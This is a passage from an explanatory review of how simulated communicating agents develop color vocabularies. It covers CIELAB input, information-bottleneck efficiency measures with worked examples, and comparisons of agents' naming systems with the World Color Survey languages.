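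Another defense of CIELAB is that it roughly preserves the similarity relations among colors that people share. Part of what defines red, for example, is that it is closer to orange than to green. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses a related argument that language models' words could have meaning because the relations among those words match the relations in people's minds.

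Similarity is only part of the answer, though. Reversing the sign of a* for every chip would swap reds and greens but leave all distances the same, because the formula squares each difference. Agents trained on the reversed chips would do just as well with mirror-image vocabularies. The distances determine which colors belong together but not which of them is red. The experimenter's list supplies that information by connecting each set of coordinates to a physical chip that speakers of 110 languages have named.

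This connection makes the defense testable. Researchers can check whether agents and people group the same chips, and the result could go either way. With one-hot codes, we already know from the shuffling argument that the groupings would resemble human ones only by chance. CIELAB seems good enough as a stand-in for perception for studying how a perceptual space affects categories, but using it is much weaker evidence that the agents mean anything by their words.

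Most of these simulations also give both agents identical coordinates, as if everyone saw colors the same way. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026), agents that received different kinds of input could still communicate, but they needed longer messages, and the listeners were less certain what the messages meant.

### What happened with images

People designed CIELAB, so one reason to give agents rawer input is to let them find their own categories. Two studies from 2018 show why this is difficult.

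Lazaridou and colleagues had agents play the same kind of discrimination game with two kinds of input. In the symbolic version, each of 463 concepts, such as "cat" or "sofa", was a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as having a tail. These lists are less arbitrary than NeLLCom's labels, because a goat shares more attributes with a sheep than with a bicycle. The listener chose among five concepts, so guessing would win 20% of games. With messages of up to two symbols, the agents won 92.0% of games, using 31 messages for 363 concepts. With up to ten symbols, they won 98.5%, using 355 messages.

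Similar concepts also tended to get similar messages. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this with topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two meanings are and how alike their messages are, which has a maximum of 1. It rose from 0.13 with the shortest messages to 0.26 with the longest.

The distractors affected which concepts shared a message. With random distractors, similar concepts often shared one. When the target and distractors were things that tend to appear together in photographs, such as sheep and goats, the concepts that shared a message were less alike, because the agents had to tell sheep from goats.

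In the pixel version, the agents saw computer-generated images, each showing a single object in one of eight colors and five shapes, and their networks had to learn to process the images from the game alone. Lazaridou and colleagues varied the game's rules in four ways.

| Game | Candidates | Distinct messages | Success rate | What the messages described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same view for both agents | 20 | 1,068 | 93.7% | Mainly the object's position |
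| B: same view | 2 | 13 | 93.2% | Nothing easy to interpret |
| C: different views | 2 | 8 | 86.0% | Mainly color |
| D: different views, five colors and five shapes | 2 | 5 | 90.4% | Color only |

In game D the agents developed exactly one message per color and ignored shape. In game A, which used the same kind of images, they mostly reported where the object was. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the messages were ad hoc conventions fitted to a particular game. An experimenter who gives agents CIELAB coordinates avoids this problem by deciding beforehand that the messages will be about color.

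In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found a more serious problem. They reran two games from a 2017 paper by Lazaridou, Baroni and a colleague, using photographs of the same 463 concepts. A network trained to classify photographs first turned each picture into 4,096 numbers. The speaker saw two pictures, one marked as the target, and sent one of 100 symbols. In the easier game, the listener saw the same two pictures. In the harder one, it saw different pictures of the same concepts, such as another beaver, which should have pushed the agents to communicate about beavers rather than details of one photograph.

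Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the speaker's network, in the listener's network and in the original input, and correlated these similarities. In the easier game, the similarities in successful speakers and listeners correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98) but only weakly with those in the input (0.33). Two similar pictures of avocados became very dissimilar in the speaker's network, while pictures of a cabin in a field and of a telephone became nearly identical.

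Finally, the experimenters replaced the picture descriptions with random numbers. Agents from the easier game still won 95% of their games and those from the harder game 87%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the symbols did not mean things like "beaver". When the experimenters swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the speaker was comparing its two inputs, somewhat as a person might say "the lighter one", which works for almost any pair without naming either.

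Ben Zion and colleagues' result helps explain this, since a discrimination game doesn't require the inputs behind a message to have anything in common. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) proposes a related mechanism, in which agents build something like a checksum from low-level details of the image. Two agents can even succeed without using a signal in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents earned the maximum reward while interpreting the signals differently about half the time, and those that had settled into such misunderstandings could not adapt to new partners.

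These failures are less likely in color games. Chaabouni and colleagues' speaker saw only the target, so it couldn't compare the target with the distractor, and three coordinates contain far fewer accidental details to exploit than 4,096 numbers. Some of Zhang and colleagues' speakers see the distractors and could send relative messages, but those agents start with English color words. The image results still show that continuous input doesn't guarantee human-like concepts, so researchers have to compare the agents' vocabularies with human ones instead of relying on the success rate.

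Newer studies suggest that a perceptual space makes some words much easier to learn than others. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) taught programs invented words for groups of photographs, which a vision network had placed in a fixed space. The programs learned words for a single category most easily, could still learn words that joined two neighboring categories, and scored close to chance on words that joined distant ones. For pairs of categories that were close in meaning but not in appearance, or the reverse, distance in the image space explained about 25% of the variation in learning that relatedness of meaning left unexplained, while relatedness of meaning added almost nothing. Part of this follows from the design, since the main learner stored one average position per word, and the average of two distant groups lies near neither.

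Number is another domain with a natural order. Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026), in *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, trained agents to communicate the number of items. The agents developed precise signals for the quantities they had practiced. For larger quantities, agents using discrete symbols typically reused the symbol for the highest number they knew, whereas a person would combine number words.

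## How is an agents' color vocabulary compared with a human one?

Researchers measure how efficient the agents' vocabulary is, meaning how much it conveys about colors for its level of detail, and how closely it matches the naming systems of actual languages. A vocabulary can be very efficient without resembling any human one.

### Complexity and accuracy

Adding color words makes a language's descriptions more precise but its vocabulary more complex, from a single word that distinguishes no colors to a separate word for each of the survey's 330 chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, proposed that languages handle this trade-off almost as well as possible. They tested this with the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping the information that matters.

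In their model, a speaker who sees a chip has only a blurred idea of it. This idea, which they call a meaning, is a cloud of probability around the chip in CIELAB:

m(u) ∝ exp(−d² / (2 × 64))

Here u is any chip in the set, d is its distance from the chip the speaker sees, and ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. The variance of 64 gives the cloud a standard deviation of 8 units, roughly the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. After hearing a word, the listener averages the clouds of all the chips the speaker might have seen, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

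The model measures information in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

Complexity, written I(M;W), is the information that words carry about the speaker's meanings:

I(M;W) = Σ p(c) q(w|c) log₂[q(w|c) / q(w)]

The sum runs over all chips and words, where p(c) is how often chip c comes up, q(w|c) is the probability that the speaker uses word w for it, and q(w) is how common w is overall.

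Accuracy, written I(W;U), is the information that words carry about the intended color:

I(W;U) = Σ q(w) m̂(u|w) log₂[m̂(u|w) / m₀(u)]

This sum also runs over all chips and words. m̂(u|w) is the probability the listener gives to chip u after hearing word w, and m₀(u) is the chip's probability before the listener hears the word.

Complexity depends on how many words people have and how they use them. Eight equally common words with sharp borders have a complexity of 3 bits, but the complexity would be zero if speakers picked among the eight at random for every chip. Carlsson and colleagues calculated that the survey's languages range from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, about the same as two to six equally common words with sharp borders.

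### An example with four chips

In a simple example, four equally likely chips lie on a line in CIELAB, at positions 0, 10, 40 and 50. A speaker who sees chip 0 gives it a weight of 1, chip 10 a weight of exp(−100/128) = 0.458, and the other two chips almost nothing. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.686 for chip 0 and 0.314 for chip 10. The two weights are swapped for a speaker who sees chip 10, and chips 40 and 50 follow the same pattern.

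Suppose the speaker has two words and always uses the same word for a given chip. If each word covers two chips, then q(w|c) is 1 and q(w) is 0.5, so the complexity is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. This is true however we pair the chips.

The accuracy does depend on the pairing. If one word covers 0 and 10, the listener averages their clouds:

(0.686, 0.314, 0, 0) and (0.314, 0.686, 0, 0) give (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)

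Each chip had a probability of 0.25 before the word, so the word carries 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. The other word carries the same amount. (Without rounding, the accuracy is 0.996.)

If one word instead covers 0 and 40, the average is different:

(0.686, 0.314, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.686, 0.314) give (0.343, 0.157, 0.343, 0.157)

The word now carries 2 × 0.343 × log₂(0.343/0.25) + 2 × 0.157 × log₂(0.157/0.25) = 0.313 − 0.211 = 0.10 bits. The listener can hardly rule anything out, because chip 0 might have been chip 10 and chip 40 might have been chip 50.

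| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four chips | 0 | 0 |
| 0 with 10, and 40 with 50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 with 40, and 10 with 50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A word for each chip | 2 | 1.10 |

Going from two words to four doubles the complexity but adds only 0.10 bits of accuracy, because the speaker can't reliably tell 0 from 10.

### The limit curve and inefficiency

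The information bottleneck combines the two quantities into one score, where lower is better:

F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

β sets the weight on each bit of accuracy. Accuracy can never exceed complexity, so if β is 1 or less, no system scores better than a single word, which scores zero. Among the four systems in the table, the single word is best until β reaches about 1.004, pairing the neighbors is best from there to about 9.8, and a word for each chip is best above that.

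Zaslavsky and colleagues searched for the best naming system at each of 1,500 values of β, allowing words to have fuzzy borders. Plotting the accuracy of these systems against their complexity gives the limit curve, which no naming system can lie above. The search guarantees only a local optimum at each step, so the curve is an estimate. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues later reimplemented the model in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (2022).

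The inefficiency of a language is how far it falls short of this curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues find the β at which the language's score is closest to the best possible score, then divide the remaining difference by β. If the language and the optimal system have the same complexity, the result is how much less accurate the language is. In the example, the inefficiency is about zero for pairing the neighbors and about 0.89 bits for pairing 0 with 40.

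Chaabouni and colleagues use the same clouds but define inefficiency as the straight-line distance to the nearest point on the curve. The curve climbs at nearly 45 degrees around human languages, so a language there that is 0.18 bits less accurate than the curve allows would score only about 0.13 on their measure. The two kinds of score are therefore not interchangeable.

### What Zaslavsky and colleagues found

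The survey's languages lie close to the curve, with an average inefficiency of 0.18 bits. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, so the trade-off in human languages favors accuracy only slightly over simplicity. At that β, one more bit of complexity adds about 0.97 bits of accuracy, much like the step from one word to two in the example. Languages seem to stop gaining complexity before each extra bit adds much less accuracy.

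The result depends to some extent on how often speakers need to mention each color, which nobody has measured directly. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred these frequencies from the naming data, which risks circularity, so they tested the model on languages left out of the estimate. The average of 0.18 comes from those tests. When they instead assumed that all chips come up equally often, the average rose to 0.24. The languages still lay near the curve, but the optimal systems resembled them less.

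Like real languages, the optimal systems have categories with fuzzy borders and sometimes leave areas with no dominant name. As β rises, new categories split off from old ones in an order that roughly follows the sequence Berlin and Kay proposed.

The simplest languages are the main exception. The model predicts that a yellow category appears first, followed by black, white and red, but the survey languages with three main words have categories for black, white and red and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues link the early yellow category to the irregular positions of the chips in CIELAB, and the category also appears when all chips are equally frequent. They suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient without being optimal. The choice of color space may also contribute to the mismatch, since a red category appeared much earlier when they repeated the analysis in CIELUV.

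They also varied the size of the clouds. The average inefficiency was 0.13 with a variance of 36 instead of 64, and 0.26 with a variance of 500. The variance of 500 corresponds exactly to the similarity function exp(−0.001 × d²) that Kågebäck and colleagues used as their reward. Their agents therefore earned credit for much larger misses than the standard clouds would suggest, so the game and the usual efficiency score differ in how much error they allow.

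### Measuring similarity to human languages

Carlsson and colleagues showed that an efficient color vocabulary is not necessarily human-like. They built 800 artificial naming systems by placing word centers at random among the chips and making each word less likely to be used for chips farther from its center in CIELAB. All of the systems were close to the limit curve, and they were typically more efficient than the human languages, but 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey.

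They measured this with generalized normalized information distance, or gNID, which Zaslavsky and colleagues had introduced. Imagine that a speaker of one language and a speaker of another name the same chip independently. If the languages divide colors similarly, one speaker's word tells us a lot about the other's. The formula is:

gNID = 1 − I(W₁;W₂) / max[I(W₁;W₁′), I(W₂;W₂′)]

I(W₁;W₂) is the information that the first speaker's word carries about the second's. Each term in the denominator is the same quantity for two speakers who share a language. The measure doesn't depend on which symbols are used as words, so it can compare human color terms with agents' arbitrary labels, such as 17 and 402.

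In the four-chip example, the system that pairs neighbors and the system that pairs 0 with 40 have a gNID of 1 from each other, because knowing a chip's word in one system gives no information about its word in the other. The neighbor-pair system and a system with a separate word for each chip share 1 bit of information, and the larger of the two possible denominators is 2 bits, so their gNID is 0.5.

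The older measure, NID, can give a language a nonzero distance from itself because it divides by the entropy of the words, a measure of how varied they are. gNID corrects this by dividing by the information that speakers of the same language share. Suppose everyone uses one word for 0 and 10 nine times out of ten and another word for 40 and 50 nine times out of ten, swapping them otherwise. Two such speakers agree only 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. NID would put this language at a distance of 0.68 from itself, whereas gNID would put it at 0.

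On average, a survey language had a gNID of 0.18 to its matching optimal system under the information bottleneck model, compared with 0.47 under a rival model, based on earlier work by Regier, Kemp and Kay, that measures complexity by the number of words. When Zaslavsky and colleagues compared only the most common word for each chip, the two models did about equally well (0.31 and 0.32 on the older measure). The information bottleneck model is better mainly at predicting how people vary in naming the same chip.

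The adjusted Rand index is a simpler alternative for naming systems that give each chip exactly one word. It counts the pairs of chips that both systems put under one word and corrects the count for chance:

ARI = (n − e) / (a − e)

Here n is the number of chip pairs that both systems group together, e is the number expected by chance given the category sizes, and a is the number of pairs a system groups together, averaged over the two systems. Identical systems score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. In the example, each pairing of the four chips groups two pairs together, so a = 2. The neighbor pairing and the 0-with-40 pairing have no pairs in common, so n = 0, and chance would give e = 0.67. The index is therefore (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67) = −0.5.

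### Well-formedness and convexity

Other scores measure the shape of the categories. Well-formedness, from the 2007 study by Regier, Kay and Khetarpal, adds up a value for every pair of chips. A pair under the same word contributes its similarity, and a pair under different words contributes 1 minus its similarity. In the example, grouping the neighbors together scores 4.92, the highest possible, and grouping 0 with 40 scores 2.11.

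Regier and his colleagues tested the score only on systems of up to six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, applied it to the eleven categories found in most industrialized societies and got unsatisfactory results. They got mixed results for seven to ten categories, and suggest that other criteria come into play as vocabularies grow.

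A category is convex if any color lying between two of its members also belongs to it. To measure how close a word's category is to convex, researchers find its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all its chips. The degree of convexity is the number of chips in the category divided by the number of chips in the hull. For example, suppose three chips lie on a line at 0, 10 and 40. A word for the chips at 0 and 40 has a degree of 2/3, because its hull also contains the chip at 10. A word for the chips at 0 and 10 has a degree of 1, because its hull contains no other chips.

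Researchers score a whole naming system by averaging its words' degrees of convexity, usually weighting each word by the number of chips it covers. If one word covers 300 chips with a degree of 0.6 and three words cover ten chips each with a degree of 1, the weighted average is 0.64 and the unweighted one is 0.90. A word for a single chip always has a degree of 1, so a vocabulary with many rare words can have a high unweighted average. At the other extreme, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a system with only one word is perfectly convex.

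The measure can also be too lenient because it checks only the chips in the set. If the chips lay on a perfect sphere, the hull of any group would contain no other chips, and even a random vocabulary would score 1. The survey's chips lie mostly on the surface of a less regular solid, and random vocabularies score much lower than human ones. Still, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) argue in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* that a score of 1 shows only that the data are consistent with convex categories.

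They also showed that convexity does not guarantee efficiency, since many of the 971,525 perfectly convex color naming systems they generated were highly inefficient. An optimal category also need not be convex. For example, if a friend needs to know only whether to turn or go straight, "straight" usefully covers both forward and backward, even though left and right lie between them.

### Does a good score just restate the choice of space?

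The measures of accuracy, inefficiency, well-formedness and convexity all use CIELAB. Gyevnar and colleagues note that the clouds put an implicit order on the colors, and that this order governs how the model compresses them. Agents that receive CIELAB coordinates tend to group neighboring chips, so they often score well even if their vocabularies have little in common with human ones. For example, Carlsson and colleagues' random systems, which involved no communication, had a median inefficiency of only 0.09 bits.

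Complexity, gNID and the adjusted Rand index use no color distances, so using them to compare agents directly with human languages relies less on CIELAB. For scores that do use CIELAB, researchers need to know how well a system with the same general form but the wrong colors would score.

Zaslavsky and colleagues made this comparison by rotation, a method Kay and Regier had already used on the survey. They shifted each language's naming system around the chart's 40 columns of hue to make 39 hypothetical versions of it. Each version keeps the number of words and their layout and fuzziness on the chart, but the words name different hues. Because the chips form an irregular solid in CIELAB, shifting the words changes how well they fit it. In 93% of languages, the real system was more efficient than all 39 rotated versions. The estimated color frequencies came from the unrotated languages and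 might have favored them, so Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the test with equal frequencies and got 98%.

Convexity does much worse on this test. Imel and Zaslavsky found that only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all their rotated versions. Most human color categories may well be roughly convex, but the rotated ones are too, so a high convexity score is weak evidence that an agent's vocabulary is human-like.

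The choice of control affects the comparison too. Zaslavsky and colleagues also generated 1,800 random systems, which were less efficient on average than the real languages, but Carlsson and colleagues found the opposite with theirs. Zaslavsky's team gave each word its own randomly stretched cloud, while Carlsson's gave all the words in a system round clouds of the same, usually larger, size. This difference may explain the disagreement, and it means "more efficient than chance" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined chance.

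Rotation can also check whether a match with human languages is more than a shared tendency to group neighboring chips. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, did this for vocabularies that had passed through chains of human learners. Rotating the vocabularies halfway around the hue circle made their match with the survey clearly worse, which should not have happened if regular categories alone explained the match. The same test works for agents, but only for hue. Shifting the columns leaves every word at the same lightness, so the test can't show whether agents separate light from dark as people do.

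## Do agents rewarded only for being understood settle on a few efficient color words?

Kågebäck and colleagues (2020) and Chaabouni and colleagues (2021) rewarded their agents only for communicating a color successfully, yet the agents in both experiments settled on a few efficient words. Kågebäck and colleagues attribute the small number of words to random noise that they added, while Chaabouni and colleagues attribute it to the speaker having to send one whole word at a time.

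### How noise sets the number of words

In their 2020 experiment, Kågebäck and colleagues used the reconstruction game with 50 words for the 330 chips. They added random noise to each chip's CIELAB coordinates before the speaker saw them, and to each of the 50 slots of the speaker's message. In the main experiment they kept the message noise constant and varied the color noise over ten levels, doubling its variance at each step from 1 to 512. They trained 25 pairs of agents at each level.

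More noise led to fewer words. The vocabularies they went on to compare with human ones had between 3 and 11.

An example with two color chips 20 units apart shows how noise reduces the value of a second word. If the chips share a word, the listener has to guess, earning 1 for the right chip and 0.67 for the wrong one, or about 0.84 on average. With a word for each chip and no noise, the listener always earns 1, so the second word adds about 0.16. It still adds nearly that much when the noise has a variance of 16. At the highest noise level, the standard deviation is 22.6 units, more than the distance between the chips, and the speaker sees a color closer to the wrong chip about a third of the time. The average reward with two words is then only 0.89, so the second word adds less than 0.06.

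Noise on the message also discourages large vocabularies. Each word has a slot in the message, and when the speaker is sure of its word, that word's slot holds a value near 1 and the others hold values near 0. With a noise variance of 0.1, a listener choosing the larger of two slots would get the word wrong about 1.3% of the time, and each additional word adds another slot that could have the largest value by chance. When Kågebäck and colleagues raised this noise, the number of words fell quickly at first and then leveled off.

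The color noise is meant to reflect how things in nature vary in color. A tree looks different from season to season, so a very exact color word is of little use for picking it out, whereas exact colors matter more in an industrial society. This is a reasonable explanation for why vocabularies differ in size, but the simulation can't test it because nobody has measured how much color noise a given community encounters.

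The noise seems to affect the number of words much more than how those words divide up the colors. Kågebäck and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to compare agents that had arrived at the same number of words. Pairs of six-word vocabularies scored 0.54 overall and 0.49 when both came from the same noise level. Pairs from the same noise level agreed noticeably better only when the vocabularies had three words (0.32 against 0.27).

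These agents settle on a few words largely because the experimenters increased the noise. Kågebäck and colleagues make a similar point when they compare the noise to the complexity penalty in the information bottleneck, which also shrinks the vocabulary. Carlsson and colleagues later ran the game with strictly discrete words, as part of a larger experiment, and got vocabularies whose complexity extended well above the human range. They describe this as the same experiment, but it differed in several ways that could matter. They seem to have added no noise to the colors, the speaker began by learning a random set of names, and each phase of training lasted only 1,000 updates.

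### How close the agents came to human languages

Kågebäck and colleagues mainly measured communication cost, which is the listener's surprise, in bits, on learning which chip the speaker had in mind. They did not use the information-bottleneck scores. With one word for all 330 equally likely chips, the communication cost is log₂(330), or 8.4 bits. Halving the number of chips a word could refer to lowers it by one bit.

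They compared the agents with the World Color Survey languages that had the same number of words, with a random division of the chips, and with correlation clustering, an algorithm that divides the chips to maximize well-formedness without any agents or communication. The agents' communication costs were close to those of the human languages. Both had much lower costs than the random division and somewhat higher costs than the clustering. The agents' well-formedness was close to the best possible value and similar to that of several human languages.

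They also estimated a second version of the cost from how often a speaker uses each word for each chip. This version is less informative than it looks, because if every chip has exactly one word and the listener considers all the chips under that word equally likely, the cost depends only on how many chips each word covers. In the earlier example with four chips, pairing 0 with 10 and pairing 0 with 40 both cost 1 bit.

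The adjusted Rand index asks the more direct question of whether the agents and the people group the same chips. The averages for some of the vocabulary sizes were:

| Words | Human with human | Agents with agents | Human with agents | Human with clustering | Agents with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
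| 8 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Clustering colors in CIELAB produced categories more like those of human languages than the agents' categories were, at every vocabulary size from 3 to 11 words. At six words, the clustering scored 0.40 and the agents 0.28, a gap far larger than the uncertainty in either score. Training the agents on strictly discrete messages raised their six-word score only to 0.30.

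Only four survey languages have three color words and only two have ten, so the high agreement among human languages in those rows may not mean much. Agents with three or four words probably score low because such small vocabularies appear only when the noise is strong enough to hide much of the CIELAB information.

Random divisions score zero, so the agents beat chance at every size. Any system that groups neighboring chips is likely to do the same. Rotated human systems would be a harder test, which Kågebäck and colleagues left for later work.

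Kågebäck and colleagues also watched one vocabulary grow during training. New words mostly took over part of a region that an older word had covered, which is how Berlin and Kay thought human color vocabularies develop. But the order in which the categories appeared did not match the human order very well. Kågebäck and colleagues attributed the remaining differences to features of human biology and of the environment that their simple agents lack.

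### A game with more words than colors

Chaabouni and colleagues had their agents play the discrimination game with 1,024 words. They varied how far apart the target and distractor colors had to be, which they call discriminative need, instead of adding noise to the colors. They reason that a society with many manufactured goods has to distinguish subtler shades than other societies do. As indirect support, they cite a 2017 study by Edward Gibson and colleagues, which found that the Tsimané, a nonindustrialized people, use color words mainly to tell familiar artificial objects apart.

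Chaabouni and colleagues tried seven minimum distances between the target and the distractor, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the distances between all pairs of chips. At the 50th percentile, the distractor is always at least the median distance from the target. The agents failed to learn below the 20th percentile, and above the 80th some chips had no distractor far enough away.

These games require coarser distinctions than the word "discrimination" suggests. Given how widely the chips spread along the three axes, two chips picked at random are typically 60 to 70 units apart. So in the middle setting, the agents probably never had to distinguish colors as close as the pure red and the orange from the earlier example, which are 61 units apart.

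With 20 random starts for each setting, 60 pairs reached the required success rate of 95%. All 60 naming systems lay near the information-bottleneck limit, and their inefficiency fell within the human range. Their complexity ran from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as the survey's languages. A separate word for each chip would give a complexity of 8.4 bits, so even the agents' most complex system reached only a third of the complexity available to them.

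Higher discriminative need led to modestly more complex vocabularies. The trend across the seven settings was statistically significant, but no two settings differed significantly. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that discriminative need could account for some of the variation among languages but not for how narrow the range is.

Some of that narrowness probably comes from the 95% threshold. Pairs with too few words can't win 95% of their games, so the researchers discarded them, which left the simplest vocabularies out of the comparison. The threshold doesn't explain the upper end of the range, because nothing in the selection removes complex vocabularies.

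For reasons that remain unexplained, none of the agents used a two-word system, and none of the survey's languages do either. Even when Chaabouni and colleagues changed the game so that two words were enough to win every time, the agents developed at least three.

The agents' vocabularies are toward the complex end of the survey's range. Chaabouni and colleagues suspect this reflects the survey's focus on nonindustrialized societies, since English, which they added for comparison, is more complex than any of the agents' vocabularies.

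They are less emphatic about the categories themselves. In the main paper, they say the agents divide the colors in a way not radically different from humans, and they point to the convexity of the categories, which is weak evidence of human-likeness. In the supplement, which Carlsson and colleagues quote, they concede that the categories "depart to some extent" from typical human ones. This does not contradict the efficiency result, because many efficient vocabularies look nothing like a human language.

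### What a perfect score would cost

The agents may have settled on a few words because they needed no more. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this with fuzzy c-means, a clustering method in which a color chip can belong partly to several clusters. They treated each clustering as a speaker whose words were the clusters, paired it with an ideal listener that knew exactly how the speaker used those words, and looked for the simplest system that won every game.

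| Minimum distance (percentile) | Complexity of the simplest clustering that wins every game (bits) | Complexity of the most successful agents (bits) | Success rate of those agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| 40 | 4.01 | 2.23 | 95.8% |
| 60 | 3.44 | 2.17 | 97.0% |
| 80 | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.8% |

At the 20th percentile, the perfect clustering is as complex as a system of 42 equally common words with sharp borders, while the best agents' system is as complex as one with about six. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the agents did not develop a larger vocabulary even though they could have benefited from one.

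The gain was small, however, and it shrinks as the vocabulary grows. By the earlier calculation, agents with ten equally broad words win 95.1% of games when any chip can be the distractor. With five such words they would win 90.1%, and with 20 they would win 97.6%. Each doubling adds one bit of complexity and removes about half of the remaining losses, so the last few percentage points take far more added complexity per point than the earlier ones.

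The same arithmetic fits another result from Chaabouni and colleagues. When any chip could be a distractor, their agents still developed efficient vocabularies but never won 95% of games. The most complex agent system had 2.8 bits, about the same as seven equal words, with which agents would win only 93% of games. Winning 95% would take ten equal words, or 3.3 bits.

The table also compares systems with different success rates. In the few cases where the clusterings won about as often as the agents, the clusterings were simpler on average. The agents' vocabularies are therefore simple compared with what perfect play requires, but simpler ones could have done about as well.

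### Loosening the channel

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the discrete channel pushed agents toward using few words. To test this, they varied the training method while fixing the minimum distance at the 50th percentile. One group trained with REINFORCE, where the speaker sends real words throughout training. The other three trained with Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10, where the speaker sends blends of words that become smoother as the temperature rises. After training, every speaker had to use real words, so the four groups differed only in how they had learned.

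Agents trained with REINFORCE developed the simplest vocabularies. Among the Gumbel-Softmax agents, complexity rose with temperature, which makes the channel smoother. At a temperature of 10, the vocabularies were also clearly less efficient, and at higher temperatures the agents rarely succeeded. Both comparisons suggest that a more discrete channel leads to simpler vocabularies, but the trend across temperatures is cleaner evidence because REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax also differ in learning method.

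The agents trained with REINFORCE failed more often, and the researchers started 180 pairs with it, compared with 60 for each temperature. They interpreted the failures as another sign of the pressure toward simplicity, since a pair can't win if its vocabulary becomes too simple. But unstable learning would also produce failures, and the failure rate alone doesn't show which was the cause.

The discrete channel has enough capacity, since one word out of 1,024 can carry 10 bits and identifying a chip takes only 8.4. The difficulty is learning to use that capacity. A blend gives the listener up to 1,024 graded numbers at once, so the agents can easily pass on small differences between colors and later turn them into separate words. With single words, the speaker has to try a new word and the listener has to learn what it means, and the pair will probably lose some rounds in the meantime.

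An earlier experiment without colors supports this account. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) showed a speaker a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and had it send one of 1,024 symbols to a listener. The listener already knew some of the digits and had to reproduce all eight. If it knew five, the message needed to carry only 3 bits, although the speaker saw all 8 and could learn which digits the listener was missing only through the outcome of the game. In successful pairs, the messages carried little more than the missing information, and lower temperatures brought them closer to the minimum. The pattern was similar when the agents had to classify pictures of handwritten digits.

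Kharitonov and colleagues also checked whether the agents had just not yet discovered richer codes. Some pairs began with messages that carried more information than the task required, and the excess disappeared during training. The pressure therefore removes detail that the agents already express, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of keeping two agents coordinated on a complex code.

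Limited network capacity does not seem to explain the simple vocabularies. Chaabouni and colleagues found that larger speakers developed simpler vocabularies, though only when the channel was discrete, and that giving the listener more capacity made no significant difference. They also note that their REINFORCE training included a standard term that encourages the speaker to vary its words, which should have increased complexity if it had any effect.

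### Is it the words or the color space?

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color naming does not depend on specific biological constraints of humans and is "a general property of discrete communication systems". This conclusion covers low complexity and efficiency, which need separate arguments. Efficiency depends on accuracy and therefore on CIELAB, a model of human vision.

A variant of the earlier shuffling argument shows that a discrete channel can't produce efficiency by itself. Suppose we gave each chip the coordinates of another chip, picked at random, and chose the distractors by these swapped distances. The agents would play the same game over the same discrete channel, with the same success rates and equally complex vocabularies. But each word would cover colors scattered across the real space, making it far less accurate, as in the four-chip example when one word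 covered 0 and 40.

In the real experiment, the coordinates and the minimum distance between target and distractor both came from CIELAB, and both favored words that each cover neighboring colors. An agent with different eyes would presumably develop words that are efficient in its own color space but may look inefficient in ours.

In *Variability in communication contexts determines the convexity of semantic category systems*, Nedelcu, Lassiter and Smith (2024) similarly object that the plain coordinates Chaabouni and colleagues used strongly favor categories that follow the input space. Their game had 400 meanings on a grid of two features, and one speaker that talked to four listeners in turn. They split the grid into 16 blocks and paired most of them at random, so that a listener never had to tell the meanings in one block from those in its partner. If all the listeners had the same pairs,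 one word could cover two distant blocks without confusing any of them.

When the four listeners shared the same pairs, the speaker took advantage of this, and its categories were less compact than when each listener had different pairs. The difference appeared mainly with smaller vocabularies, and it was much larger when the speaker received each meaning as a list of 400 numbers rather than as two plain coordinates. This fits the idea that plain coordinates keep agents' categories tied to the layout of the space. But agents given plain coordinates had less compact categories overall.

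The experiment by Nedelcu and colleagues also shows a limitation of Chaabouni and colleagues' game, in which the need to distinguish two colors depends only on their CIELAB distance. People may have to distinguish similar colors, such as those of ripe and nearly ripe fruit, and may seldom have to choose between very different ones.

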